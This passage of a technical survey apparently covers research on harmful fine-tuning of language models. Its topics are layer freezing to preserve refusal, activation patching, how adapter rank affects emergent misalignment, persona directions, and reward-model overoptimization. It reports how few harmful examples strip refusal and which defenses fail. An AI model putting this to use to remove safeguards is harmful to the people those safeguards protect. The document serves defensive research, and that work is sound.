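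In Llama-2-7B-Chat, 1.3% of the units were safety-critical, 13.3% utility-critical, 14.8% redundant and about 71% complex. Li and Kim chose the cutoffs between these categories by removing units and checking what the model lost. Without a system prompt, removing the safety-critical units raised the attack success rate from 18% to 84%, while average accuracy on six general tests fell by only 1.3 points. Refusal therefore depends heavily on these units, but it may also depend on many of the complex ones.

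They then fine-tuned two Llama models on Alpaca and on Dolly, a similar dataset, with some of the units frozen. The table shows the percentage of answers to harmful requests that GPT-4 rated highly harmful.

| Model | Training data | Before training | Nothing frozen | Safety units and top 6% of complex units frozen | Safety units and all complex units frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3 | 16.1 | 7.2 | 4.5 |
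| | Dolly | 0.3 | 18.8 | 10.6 | 9.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Alpaca | 3.0 | 23.0 | 19.4 | 18.7 |
| | Dolly | 3.0 | 37.2 | 28.2 | 23.6 |

Even the strictest freeze prevented only part of the damage. It removed between half and three quarters of the increase in Llama-2, but only about a fifth of it in Llama-3 after Alpaca training and two fifths after Dolly. It also froze most of the model, since the safety-critical and complex units make up about 72% of Llama-2. The Llama-3 results are harder to interpret because Li and Kim also froze the first 12 layers to save computation.

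The frozen models forgot less, but not simply because they had learned less. Li and Kim trained them for twice as many epochs as the unfrozen models, so that their final training loss was no higher. Accuracy on ten standard tests was about the same with and without freezing.

It is less clear that the result depended on which units were frozen. A direct test would freeze the same number of randomly chosen units. Li and Kim instead compared their method with LoRA and two other lightweight methods, all of which damaged refusal more than full fine-tuning did. They conclude that their method works because it identifies the right components, not merely because it freezes part of the model. But LoRA can change every entry of the matrices it adapts, so this comparison doesn't show the effect of freezing a random 72% of the units. Li and Kim also took the LoRA figures for Alpaca from an earlier paper.

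The same scores can be used to choose which weights to train instead of which to freeze. Li and Kim trained the original Llama-7B, which had no chat or safety training, on Alpaca while changing only the 20% of its units they considered redundant. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 9.2% to 13.4%, whereas training all the weights lowered it to 8.8%. On MMLU, however, accuracy rose more when they trained all the weights (from 32.2% to 37.8%) than when they trained only the redundant units (to 33.7%). They measured general helpfulness and ability in this experiment, not refusal.

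*Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) takes a related approach and separates safety neurons from the "foundation" neurons that support general ability before fine-tuning on a new task. The safety neurons were mostly in the first several layers, not in the middle layers that Li, Yao and colleagues identified. The two groups used different tests of importance, so both may be right about what they measured, but a developer would freeze different weights depending on which paper they followed.

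### Finding the depth at which refusal returns

Lee and colleagues, who ran the shrinking control for Safe LoRA described in the previous section, also tested layer freezing on data that directly trains a model to comply with harmful requests. They used six chat models from four families: Llama-3.1-8B, Tulu-3-8B (built from Llama 3.1), OLMo-2-7B, OLMo-2-13B, Qwen2.5-14B and Yi-1.5-9B. They fine-tuned each with LoRA on between 5 and 100 harmful examples, using three seeds per setting. Each model refused at least 91% of harmful requests before this training and at most 6% after training on 100 examples.

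The team first checked whether the damaged models still distinguished harmful prompts from benign ones. They fitted a linear classifier to each original model's internal states and applied it unchanged to the damaged version. The probability that a random harmful prompt scored higher than a random benign one was still between 0.75 and 0.995, depending on the model, layer and seed. This seems to support Guo and colleagues' view that a damaged model still represents a harmful request as harmful. However, classifiers fitted to base models with no safety training did almost as well as those fitted to the chat models, so most of this ability comes from pretraining. The scores had also shifted, so with the original cutoff between harmful and benign, accuracy was at most 60% in 49 of 72 measurements, where guessing would give 50%.

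Lee and colleagues used activation patching to find where refusal broke down. They ran the original and damaged models on the same text. For every token of the answer, they replaced the damaged model's entire internal state at one layer with the original model's, then ran the damaged model's remaining layers from there. If the model refuses again, the layers above the patch can still produce a refusal when they receive the right input, so the damage that stopped it must lie at or below the patched layer.

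In three Llama runs with 100 harmful examples, refusal returned abruptly, rising from at most 5% with patching at layer 12 to between 77% and 91% with patching at layer 15. Patching in the state from a benign prompt had almost no effect, so the recovery depended on what the original model had computed about the harmful request. The transition depth, defined as the shallowest tested layer at which refusal reached half of what patching the last layer achieved, was 15 in all three runs and averaged 17 in a separate set.

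The result seems to show which layers a developer should freeze. If the original state at layer 15 is enough to restore refusal, freezing all the layers up to that point would guarantee that the model always has that state.

### A hundred harmful examples

Lee and colleagues repeated the training with every layer up to the transition depth frozen. Freezing these layers could help just by leaving fewer weights to train, so as a control they also froze the same number of layers at the other end of the model. The table gives the results in percent, as ranges over three seeds. Llama Guard classified the answers as safe or unsafe.

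| Model | Layers frozen | Refusal with located layers frozen | Unsafe, nothing frozen | Unsafe, located layers frozen | Unsafe, same number frozen at the other end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 0–1 | 94–98 | 89–92 | 96–97 |
| Tulu-3-8B | 16 of 32 | 0–3 | 89–94 | 53–74 | 89–92 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 17 of 32 | 0–2 | 84–94 | 49–72 | 84–88 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 21 of 40 | 0–1 | 89–95 | 23–63 | 89–96 |
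| Qwen2.5-14B | 32 of 48 | 0 | 92–98 | 65–84 | 77–89 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 40 of 48 | 0–1 | 87–96 | 70–86 | 92–97 |

The freeze did not preserve explicit refusal in any of the models. In some comparison runs on OLMo-2-7B and Yi, the frozen region stopped just short of the transition depth, so freezing too few layers could explain part of the failure. It can't explain the Llama result, because the freeze extended two layers past the transition depth in the matching runs. Replacing LoRA with full fine-tuning and a gradient mask on Llama made no difference to refusal.

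The team also tested SPPFT with the layers that Li, Yao and colleagues had published for four other models. Training on 100 harmful examples reduced refusal from more than 92% to between 0% and 19%. Freezing an equally wide band higher in the model gave similar results. This shows that SPPFT's success on ordinary instructions doesn't carry over to openly harmful ones, though it doesn't contradict the original experiments, which used different data.

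The freeze made the answers less harmful and the control mostly did not, so the location of the frozen layers mattered. Some of the improvement came from answers that gave no help but contained no standard refusal phrase. Across the six models, such answers rose from 7% of the total without a freeze to 30% with one. They were fluent, and about two thirds included an explicit legal or ethical warning. For example, when a prompt asked for a program to steal a company's data, Llama repeated the request and added that it was highly illegal and unethical. Counting only refusal phrases would therefore understate the protection here, much as judges misread one-word answers in the Safe LoRA tests.

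How much freezing helps depends on the model. With the freeze, the share of answers that Llama Guard classified as unsafe was as low as 23% in one run for OLMo-2-13B, but still about 90% for Llama. Both rates are too high for a developer who wants a reliably safe model.

### How the damage moved

Lee and colleagues then applied the same patching test to the models they had trained with frozen layers. On Llama, they froze progressively more layers from the bottom up and recorded how the transition depth changed.

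With layers 0 to 5 frozen, the transition depth stayed at 15. It moved to 27 or 28 with layers 0 to 17 frozen, and to about 29 or 30 with layers 0 to 23 frozen. Some upward movement is unavoidable if the damage still occurs, because the frozen layers are identical in the original and damaged models. Patching them changes nothing, so refusal can only return higher up. But freezing layers 0 to 17 did not prevent the damage, and the transition moved about ten layers past the last frozen layer, more than the minimum. In the other five models, it moved to between two and nine layers past the last frozen layer.

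Lee and colleagues also patched in the opposite direction, with a consistent result. They took states from the Llama model they had damaged through harmful training with layers 0 to 17 frozen, and inserted them into the original model. Inserting them at layer 28 or above reduced refusal from at least 93% to zero. States from a model with comparable benign training left refusal at 70% to 85%, so most of the effect came from the harmful training.

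The two findings, that clean states at layer 15 restore refusal and that freezing those layers fails to protect it, are compatible because they concern different updates. Let h be the internal state that the original model produces at the boundary, and let φ stand for the weights above it. The log-odds of refusal are then some function

z = g(h, φ).

Ordinary harmful training changes both h and φ. Patching restores the original h but keeps the new upper weights, φ₁, so it measures g(h, φ₁). This value was high, so the changes to the upper layers did not prevent refusal by themselves. Freezing the lower layers also keeps h at its original value, but training can still change φ in any way that makes the harmful answers more likely. This training produced upper weights φ₂ for which g(h, φ₂) was very low, a result that the measurement at φ₁ could not rule out.

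When the lower layers can change, the upper ones don't have to make all the changes that remove refusal. As Lee and colleagues froze more of Llama, training made larger changes to fewer matrices. The total length of the update fell to 0.55 times its unrestricted value, but the average length in each trainable matrix rose to 1.57 times. The refusal signal also has to pass through every remaining layer to affect the answer, and the team found that the original models still depended on it at the final layer. The earlier calculation in which a rank-one update reverses a refusal therefore applies to a matrix above the boundary as well as to one below it.

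A similar result comes from knowledge editing, which changes individual facts stored in a model. Lee and colleagues cite work by Hase and others showing that the layer where patching locates a fact is not the best layer for editing it. Patching can correctly identify where a computation went wrong in one run, even if the same computation could also go wrong elsewhere.

A developer could respond by freezing almost the entire model. With only the last layer trainable, fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples still reduced refusal to 11% or less in Llama, Tulu, Qwen and Yi. But OLMo-2-7B kept 66% to 73% of its refusals, and OLMo-2-13B kept 90% to 96%, with no answers judged unsafe. Although Qwen explicitly refused at most 10% of requests, it gave unsafe answers to no more than 3%.

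Freezing only a middle band leaves the lower layers trainable too. When only the bottom four layers were trained, refusal fell to 32% or less in every model, and Llama Guard classified at least half of the answers as unsafe.

These experiments used only SFT on at most 100 harmful examples from a single collection, and they tested the full series of frozen boundaries only on Llama. Other training methods might distribute the damage differently. Still, failure in all six models is enough to reject the general claim that freezing the layers where refusal recovers will preserve it.

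### Small amounts of harmful data

Freezing worked much better when the training data contained only a few harmful examples. The number of examples differs between models because Lee and colleagues could test this only with enough of them to remove refusal when nothing was frozen. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests each model refused after training.

| Model | Harmful examples | Nothing frozen | Located layers frozen | Same number frozen at the other end |
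|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0–5 | 91–96 | 16–24 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 25 | 10–18 | 95–98 | 30–50 |
| Tulu-3-8B | 25 | 1–5 | 21–52 | 1–5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 25 | 0–2 | 33–60 | 26–35 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 10 | 5–13 | 85–93 | 80–87 |

The freeze kept refusal near its original level in Llama and OLMo-2-7B and preserved part of it in Tulu and Qwen. For Yi, the control worked nearly as well, so the benefit may have come from training only eight layers, regardless of which eight. OLMo-2-13B is absent because neither five nor ten harmful examples removed its refusals.

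With the freeze, Llama's refusal held after fine-tuning on ten harmful examples but had collapsed with 25. A developer who tested only ten would conclude that the freeze works, and one who tested only 100 would conclude that it does nothing. Lee and colleagues recommend reporting the amount of harmful data at which a freeze fails, along with the range in which it helps.

They also tested a case that a company offering fine-tuning is more likely to face, where a customer's data are mostly legitimate but include some harmful examples. Each dataset for Llama contained 100 examples. With 5% harmful data, the model refused 74% to 92% of harmful requests when its lower layers were frozen, compared with at most 10% without a freeze and 6% with the control. The share of answers judged unsafe was 8% to 16% with the freeze and 78% to 94% without it.

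The model still learned the customer's task. Its average loss on new examples fell from 1.94 before training to between 1.52 and 1.56 with the freeze, and to between 1.44 and 1.53 without it. The freeze prevented most of the harm from five bad examples and only slightly reduced task performance. When 15% of the training data was harmful, the refusal rate dropped to between 8% and 14%, although the model learned the task just as well. When 35% was harmful, the refusal rate was at most 4%.

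Freezing can therefore protect a customer who accidentally includes a few harmful examples, but it does not stop someone who controls the training data and sets out to remove refusal.

The 5% figure shouldn't serve as a general safety limit. Every dataset had 100 examples, so 5% always meant five harmful ones, and the experiment can't show whether the share or the number matters. A dataset of 10,000 examples, 1% of them harmful, would be below 5% but contain 100 harmful examples, as many as the entirely harmful dataset on which the freeze failed. Filtering could reduce the number of harmful examples before training, and the freeze might protect against the few it missed, but Lee and colleagues did not test the two together.

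## Adapter size and the spread of narrow harmful training

A tight constraint on the update might prevent emergent misalignment by leaving too little room for a broad change in behavior. It might also make emergent misalignment worse, if a broad change is the easiest way to fit the data under that constraint.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) showed in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* that a single rank-1 adapter is enough to make a model broadly misaligned. They released datasets of harmful advice on medicine, finance and extreme sports, which produce the effect more strongly than insecure code does in most open models. They also found broad misalignment under full fine-tuning, which removes the adapter's constraint, though only in models of up to 14 billion weights, as Drake and Eberstadt (2026) note in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*.

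A rank-1 adapter can still have a strong effect. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated the rank-1 setup on Qwen2.5-14B with α = 256, which multiplies the product BA by 256. They also trained rank-32 adapters throughout the model with α = 64, a factor of only 2 under LoRA's standard scaling. Training on risky financial advice misaligned the model in both cases, which confirms that a single direction can be enough to cause misalignment. Because the rank-1 run also had twice the learning rate, the comparison doesn't show whether a lower rank spreads more harm or less.

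### Insecure code at different ranks

Drake and Eberstadt tested this more directly, using the insecure-code data from Betley and colleagues. They trained the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-32B with LoRA and with full fine-tuning, and trained controls on safe answers to the same coding requests. The adapters had rank 32, covered all linear layers and used rank-stabilized scaling, which multiplies BA by α/√r instead of α/r. They trained each model for one pass through 6,000 examples.

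They then asked each model eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, usually collecting 800 answers in total. A judging model scored the answers for alignment and coherence, and an answer counted as misaligned only if it was also coherent. For the instruction-tuned model, 3.4% of answers were misaligned after LoRA and 0.3% after full fine-tuning. For the base model, the figures were 1.8% and 0.06%.

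The rate of misaligned answers under full fine-tuning stayed near zero in four repeated runs. When Drake and Eberstadt varied the learning rate from 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵ and trained for up to three epochs, at most 1.6% of coherent prose answers were misaligned. The low rate is therefore unlikely to be due to a badly chosen learning rate for full fine-tuning, though that could explain Rottman and colleagues' result.

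Within LoRA, misalignment fell as the rank rose:

| Rank | Misaligned, share of all answers (%) | Misaligned, share of coherent prose (%) | Insecure code (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4 | 15.8 | 1.4 |
| 8 | 7.4 | 10.9 | 3.2 |
| 32 | 5.1 | 6.6 | 1.4 |
| 64 | 1.3 | 3.1 | 5.4 |

The prose column matters because models trained on code often answer ordinary questions with code, which can make them look better behaved than they are. Misalignment fell in that column too, but between ranks 32 and 64 it fell only about twofold as a share of coherent prose, compared with about fourfold as a share of all answers. Part of the fourfold drop therefore came from the model writing less prose.

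Each rank had only one training run. The rank-32 rate was 5.1% in this series, 3.4% in the main comparison and 4.75% in a later experiment, so differences of a point or two between neighboring ranks could be chance. The drop from 10.4% to 1.3% is too large to be chance, but the scaling factor α/√r may also have changed with rank. If α stayed at 64, the scaling factor fell from 64 at rank 1 to 8 at rank 64.

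The pattern also depended on model size. In the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models of the same family, misalignment stayed at or below about 2% at every rank, with no peak at rank 1. A developer who tested only those models would conclude that rank made no difference.

Full fine-tuning offered no such protection. After full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, about 22% of the 32-billion-weight model's answers were misaligned, compared with about 1% after training on good advice. The 7-billion-weight model reached about 24%. The rate was 13.9% after training on risky financial advice and 6.4% after training on dangerous sports advice, although the sports advice was independently rated the most openly harmful of the four datasets. How harmful the examples look is therefore a poor predictor of how far the harm will spread.

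### Amplifying an existing persona

Drake and Eberstadt attribute the insecure-code results to the capacity of the update. Earlier research found directions in a model's internal states that correspond to a harmful character, or misaligned persona. A low-rank adapter has too little capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, but strengthening one of these directions makes insecure code somewhat more likely. Training therefore amplifies the persona, which affects answers on every subject. Full fine-tuning has enough capacity for the separate skill, so training can teach it without amplifying the persona.

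To look for this in the model's internal states, they subtracted the average state for aligned answers from the average for misaligned ones, which gives a persona direction P. They then measured how fine-tuning had shifted the states on a fixed set of prompts, and took the cosine between that shift and P. The cosine was 0.17 at rank 1, 0.11 at rank 32, 0.05 at rank 64 and −0.10 after full fine-tuning, compared with about zero for a random direction. Even at rank 1, P accounts for only about 3% of the shift's squared length (0.17²).

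The negative value for full fine-tuning is weak evidence about insecure code, because it averaged −0.073 over four runs for the instruction-tuned model, and full fine-tuning on secure code gave a similar −0.065. The positive values for LoRA are more informative. Drake and Eberstadt estimated P from models trained with LoRA on insecure code, which makes it easier for the shift in those models to line up with P. But LoRA on secure code gave a cosine of about zero, and the difference between the two kinds of code held across five runs.

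They also tested whether the direction affects behavior. Adding it to the internal states of a different model that shared only its pretraining with the source made 2.8% of answers misaligned on average, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. In the model trained on bad medical advice, removing that model's own persona direction cut misaligned answers from 21% to 10%, while removing random directions had almost no effect. The persona therefore contributes to the harm, but about half of the misaligned answers remained without that direction.

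The evidence that the persona is a shortcut for learning insecure code is weaker. Before training, moving the internal states toward the persona lowered the loss on insecure code (slope −0.52), but it also lowered the loss on secure code (slope −0.37), so most of the effect was unrelated to security flaws. After full fine-tuning, the slope on insecure code was only −0.004, which is consistent with the model no longer relying on the persona.

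It is also unclear how much insecure coding the fully fine-tuned model learned. At the end of training, it wrote insecure code 10.8% of the time, compared with 9.7% for the model trained on secure code. At one earlier checkpoint, the secure-code model had the higher rate, 17.2% to 10.6%. Average security scores separated the two models more consistently, but the final gap was only about five points out of 100. If full fine-tuning taught the model little about writing insecure code, its lack of broad misalignment is less surprising and is weaker evidence about capacity.

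For harmful advice, the account needs a further assumption, because this data misaligned the model even under full fine-tuning. Drake and Eberstadt propose that the natural solution for such data already lies close to broad misalignment, so training ends up there regardless of capacity. Their direct measure of this distance barely distinguished medical advice from code. The slope of the loss along the persona direction after full fine-tuning was a better indicator, and ranked all four datasets in order of their misalignment. But a random ranking of four datasets would be correct one time in 24, and the measurement requires a finished training run, so developers can't yet use it to predict misalignment before training.

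The account also predicts that LoRA on bad medical advice will cause broad misalignment at this size, but Drake and Eberstadt did not run that combination. It does not predict in which models the effects of full fine-tuning on insecure code will stay narrow. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that full fine-tuning on insecure code misaligns GPT-4o. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that insecure code may lie closer to broad misalignment in that model, but they could not measure this. In Gemma-2-27B, training on insecure code doubled the rate of insecure code, while broad misalignment reached only 1.7%, compared with 0.5% for the control.

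### Shrinking the update without limiting its rank

Full fine-tuning shifted the model's internal states about 1.75 times as far as the rank-1 adapter did. A smaller full-rank update might therefore have caused the same misalignment as LoRA. To test this, Drake and Eberstadt repeated full fine-tuning on insecure code with L2-SP, an L2 penalty on distance from the reference weights that does not limit the update's rank. They tried several values of the penalty coefficient λ.

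| λ | Misaligned answers (%) | Insecure code (%) | Coherent answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 9.9 | 59 |
| 0.0001 | 0.75 | 1.1 | 90 |
| 0.001 | 0.62 | 0.0 | 99 |
| 0.01 | 1.12 | 0.0 | 99 |

Misalignment stayed close to zero at every strength. Drake and Eberstadt conclude that the structure of the update, not its size, explains why the effects of full fine-tuning on insecure code don't spread.

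The result shows that making a full-rank update smaller isn't enough to reproduce what LoRA does. But the two strongest penalties also eliminated insecure code, so those models had learned little that could have spread. Only one run, at λ = 0.0001, restrained the update while leaving some trace of the narrow behavior. The experiment also can't show whether the penalty would reduce misalignment, because there was almost none to reduce. Training on bad medical advice would have been a better test of that.

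A second experiment supports the structural explanation more clearly. Drake and Eberstadt took the finished update from full fine-tuning on insecure code and kept only its strongest directions. The shift still pointed away from the persona, with a cosine of −0.12 when they kept one direction and −0.08 when they kept 32. On the same prompts, the shift from a trained rank-32 adapter had a cosine of +0.14. Cutting a full update down to low rank therefore gives a different result from training at low rank.

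The same procedure gave a different result for bad medical advice. Misalignment returned gradually as the number of retained directions increased, and came close to its full level only when that number was large. Full fine-tuning had thus spread the harmful change over many directions, even though Turner and colleagues found that a low-rank adapter can produce misalignment with just one. A developer therefore can't use the rank of one harmful update to determine what rank cap would prevent another.

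### Blocking the persona direction

If low-rank training spreads harm by amplifying one direction, a developer could try to block that direction and leave the rest of the update unconstrained. Drake and Eberstadt removed the persona direction from the internal states of several late layers throughout LoRA training on insecure code, then tested the model without the intervention. Misalignment in coherent prose was 2.0%, compared with 5.1% when they removed a random direction instead. The model still wrote insecure code at a similar rate, 8.0% compared with 10.4%. They ran each condition only once.

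A related intervention backfired when the 7-billion-weight model was fully fine-tuned on bad medical advice. Pushing the model's internal states away from the persona during training raised misalignment from about 24% to about 50%, with an increase of at least 23 points in each of three runs. Pushing along random directions left misalignment slightly below the original level. The proposed explanation is that training compensated by strengthening the persona further.

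The two experiments show that a constraint aimed at the right direction can increase the behavior it was supposed to prevent. That isn't enough to conclude that removing the direction would also backfire on medical advice, because the experiments differ in model size, training method and data, and pushing states away from a direction isn't the same as removing it.

Changing the data worked better than either intervention. When Drake and Eberstadt presented the insecure code as a legitimate security exercise that the user had requested, misalignment after LoRA fine-tuning fell from 4.75% to zero. This fits Betley and colleagues' finding that training on the same flawed code does little harm when the user has asked for it.

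### Higher rank, more misalignment

In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) found that rank had the opposite effect. They mainly aimed to detect misalignment from internal states during training, but they also varied the rank of adapters on the query and value matrices of four models. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers, excluding refusals, code and incoherent text.

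| Model | Rank 4 | Rank 16 | Rank 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 27 | 33 |
| Mistral-7B | 18 | 37 | 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 10 | 23 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6 | 19 | 25 |
| Average | 7 | 23 | 29 |

Each combination had one training run, but the increase from rank 4 to rank 16 was large in all four models. The training data probably explain much of the conflict with Drake and Eberstadt. This experiment used bad medical advice, insecure code and examples of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and Nghiem and colleagues don't say which of these the rates are for. Llama's 27% at rank 16 is far above the 4% they report for Llama trained on insecure code at the same rank, so most of the harm in the table probably came from the medical advice.

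They also tried full fine-tuning on risky financial advice and on subtle misinformation about medicine, law and security, which misaligned all four models at rates between 17% and 37%. Qwen had been the most resistant under LoRA, at 12% to 18% on the misinformation, but reached 28% to 34% under full fine-tuning. A dataset of numbers with sinister associations did not misalign any model under LoRA, but under full fine-tuning it gave Llama an average misalignment rate of 9.3%, above the 6% that the team treats as dangerous.

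Nghiem and colleagues suggest that low rank had been suppressing the misalignment, but slower learning would produce much the same result. In their runs, the model's internal states reached roughly their final position within 10 steps of full fine-tuning but took about 60 steps with LoRA, and a rank-4 adapter may not have learned the harmful advice as well after two passes through 1,000 examples. Comparing adapters of different ranks at the same loss on the harmful data would distinguish the two explanations.

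Nghiem and colleagues' results on internal shifts also conflict with Drake and Eberstadt's. Nghiem and colleagues tracked seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking, and found that LoRA and full fine-tuning moved the models in nearly the same direction. On the harmful datasets, the cosine between the two shifts was at least 0.91. Drake and Eberstadt found that training Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code moved it toward the persona with LoRA but away from it with full fine-tuning. Both findings may be correct, since the two teams used different data, models and directions. If so, full fine-tuning doesn't generally reverse what LoRA does.

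No rank is safe according to both sets of results. Lowering the rank to contain harmful advice could increase the harm from a hidden set of insecure code, while raising it because of Drake and Eberstadt's findings could make harmful advice spread further. Low rank isn't a reliable defense even against harmful advice, since Turner and colleagues and Rao and colleagues each used a single rank-1 adapter to misalign models. That adapter's large scaling factor may explain why it did more damage than some of Nghiem and colleagues' rank-4 adapters.

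### Different outcomes at the same rank

Models can respond very differently to the same adapter settings. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets with nearly the same settings that Drake and Eberstadt used for their main LoRA runs: rank 32, α = 64, rank-stabilized scaling, a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and one epoch. Their benchmark, EMERGE, measures eight kinds of harmful behavior, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. It excludes questions on the subject of the training data, so a model trained on bad medical advice is not scored on the medical advice it gives.

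For each behavior, they compared the rate before training, r₀, with the rate afterward, r₁:

shift = (r₁ − r₀) / (1 − r₀).

A shift of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model now shows the behavior whenever it could. If a model deceives in 40% of cases before training and 70% afterward, the shift is 0.5. Averaged over all behaviors and datasets, the shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Ministral also lost nearly seven points on tests of general ability, so some of its apparent misalignment may be lost competence.

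Model size did not explain the differences. The shift was 0.236 for Qwen3-8B, 0.197 for Qwen3-32B and 0.306 for Llama-3.3-70B. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), however, reports that misalignment rises with model size, with a correlation of 0.67. It found consistent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. EMERGE included no model that large, so it could have missed a sharp rise in misalignment that occurs only in the largest models.

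Domingues and colleagues suggest that LoRA had a limited effect on Qwen3.8-27B because the adapters didn't reach some parts of the model. Only 16 of its 64 layers use ordinary attention. The adapters covered the MLPs in every layer, but not the different mechanism that the other layers use to move information between tokens. If this explanation is right, the choice of matrices would matter far more here than rank, but they didn't test it by adapting the remaining matrices or trying full fine-tuning. Gemma-4-31B, another recent model, also had a low shift of 0.079, so newer models may simply be more resistant.

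EMERGE also casts doubt on near-zero results from the standard eight questions. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced a misalignment rate of 0.00 on those questions but a shift of 0.18 in discrimination. Across all combinations of models and datasets, the eight questions tracked the overall amount of change well but often missed which behaviors had changed, especially deception. Drake and Eberstadt used the same eight questions, so their fully fine-tuned models could have changed in ways the test didn't detect.

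How far harm spreads also depends on the task in the training data. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) built harmful datasets for every combination of three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarization). They trained adapters on each combination and tested the models on all of them. Harm spread more readily to a new subject with the same task than to a new task within the same subject. For instance, a model trained to give bad medical advice would be more likely to give bad financial advice than to write harmful medical summaries.

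The choice of test questions could be a simpler reason why harmful advice scored so much higher than insecure code in Drake and Eberstadt's full fine-tuning experiments. Several of the standard questions call for advice or opinions, and none call for code. This doesn't explain why low-rank adapters trained on the same code did more broad harm than high-rank ones.

Zhang and colleagues varied the learning schedule to try to keep harmful training narrow without changing the data. They found no strong run that learned the narrow task at least as well while staying more aligned overall. They could also use the model's internal states from before the narrow fine-tuning to predict which questions would draw misaligned answers. Both results fit the idea that the spread depends heavily on what the reference model already contains, which a constraint on the update can't change.

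Even small features of the data can distort an experiment's results. Rao and colleagues alternated between training a model on harmful and safe financial advice to see how easily it could recover. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed to realign it, and a second round of harmful training had little effect. But the safe answers were much longer than the harmful ones. When the team matched their lengths, the apparently rapid recovery largely disappeared, and harmful training could misalign the model again.

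Rao and colleagues also checked whether they could tell from the adapter's weights when misalignment began. Turner and colleagues had reported that a rank-1 adapter turns sharply at that point. To look for such turns, Rao's team compared the adapter's position at each step with its positions five steps earlier and later. They found one at about step 200 of the first harmful phase but none in the later phases, even though the model's behavior changed in those too. So having only one direction to watch did not make the change in behavior easy to detect.

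## Early stopping and low learning rates

Lower adapter rank was associated with less broad misalignment in some experiments and more in others. Stopping early and lowering the learning rate limit how far training goes without changing the rank. Both can be used with full fine-tuning or adapters, and neither needs special software.

Early stopping protects a model only if the model learns the wanted skill before the unwanted change occurs. In the quadratic model used earlier to compare early stopping with an L2 penalty, suppose that the new skill lies along a direction in which the training loss has curvature 1, and that losing refusal lies along a direction with curvature 0.05. At a learning rate of 0.1, 20 steps of gradient descent cover 88% of the distance to the skill and 10% of the distance to lost refusal, so stopping there gains most of the skill and keeps most of the refusal. If the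 curvatures are swapped, the same 20 steps remove most of the refusal and teach little of the skill. Stopping earlier or later doesn't help, because the model has always lost a larger fraction of its refusal than it has gained of the skill.

In this model, a lower learning rate only slows training. Forty steps at 0.05 cover 87% and 10% of the two distances, almost the same as 20 steps at 0.1. In language models, however, a low learning rate can have an effect that early stopping can't.

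### Stopping early and the KL penalty

An influential comparison between early stopping and an explicit penalty comes from OpenAI. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied what happens when reinforcement learning pushes a model to score well with an imperfect reward model. Human ratings would have cost too much, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion weights stood in for people. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its preferences and then used PPO to train language models to raise the proxy's score. The gold score rose at first and later fell. It followed the formula

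R = d(α − β log d), with d = √KL,

where KL is the reverse KL from the starting model, and α and β are constants for a given proxy. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at log d = α/β − 1. If α is three times β, for example, the gold score peaks at a KL of about 55 nats and falls after that.

Without a penalty, the KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so choosing when to stop also set the KL. Adding a KL penalty made the gold score level off earlier but did not raise it at any given KL. Gao and colleagues therefore described the penalty's effect on the gold score as similar to early stopping. The penalty did raise the proxy score at a given KL, which widened the gap between the two scores.

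They warned that this result could be particularly sensitive to training settings, and they tested it with only one size of language model and one size of reward model. PPO itself also discourages large changes from a recent version of the model, so even their runs without a penalty were somewhat constrained. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods such as DPO, which train no separate reward model, when GPT-4's preferences replace the gold score.

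Both papers measured the overall quality of answers. Gao and colleagues pointed out that a very small but well-targeted change can alter behavior substantially at a low KL. Refusal may be such a case, since 100 benign examples removed most of it in Guo and colleagues' experiments. A stopping point that works well for reward could therefore come much too late to preserve refusal.

### Insecure code: the skill comes first

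Most of the evidence that early stopping can prevent emergent misalignment comes from *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. The researchers trained 12 open models, with 4 to 671 billion weights, on 5,400 examples of insecure code. They used rank-32 adapters for one epoch of about 40 steps, and trained a second version of each model on secure code as a control. Every few steps, they saved a checkpoint and measured how much insecure coding the model had learned.

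They also had each checkpoint complete 240 neutral sentence openings, such as "When my existence is threatened, I would". A judging model scored three completions of each opening from 0 to 10. A model counted as misaligned if its insecure-code version scored significantly worse than its secure-code version.

Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned with both random seeds. Three other models became misaligned with one seed. For each of these seven runs, the table shows the last checkpoint that did not differ significantly from the control, so DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B have two figures each.

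| Model | Last safe step (of 40) | Skill learned by then (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 24 and 12 | 96.6 and 75.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8 and 8 | 93.3 and 100.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 28 | 87.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 32 | 100.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 36 | 98.5 |

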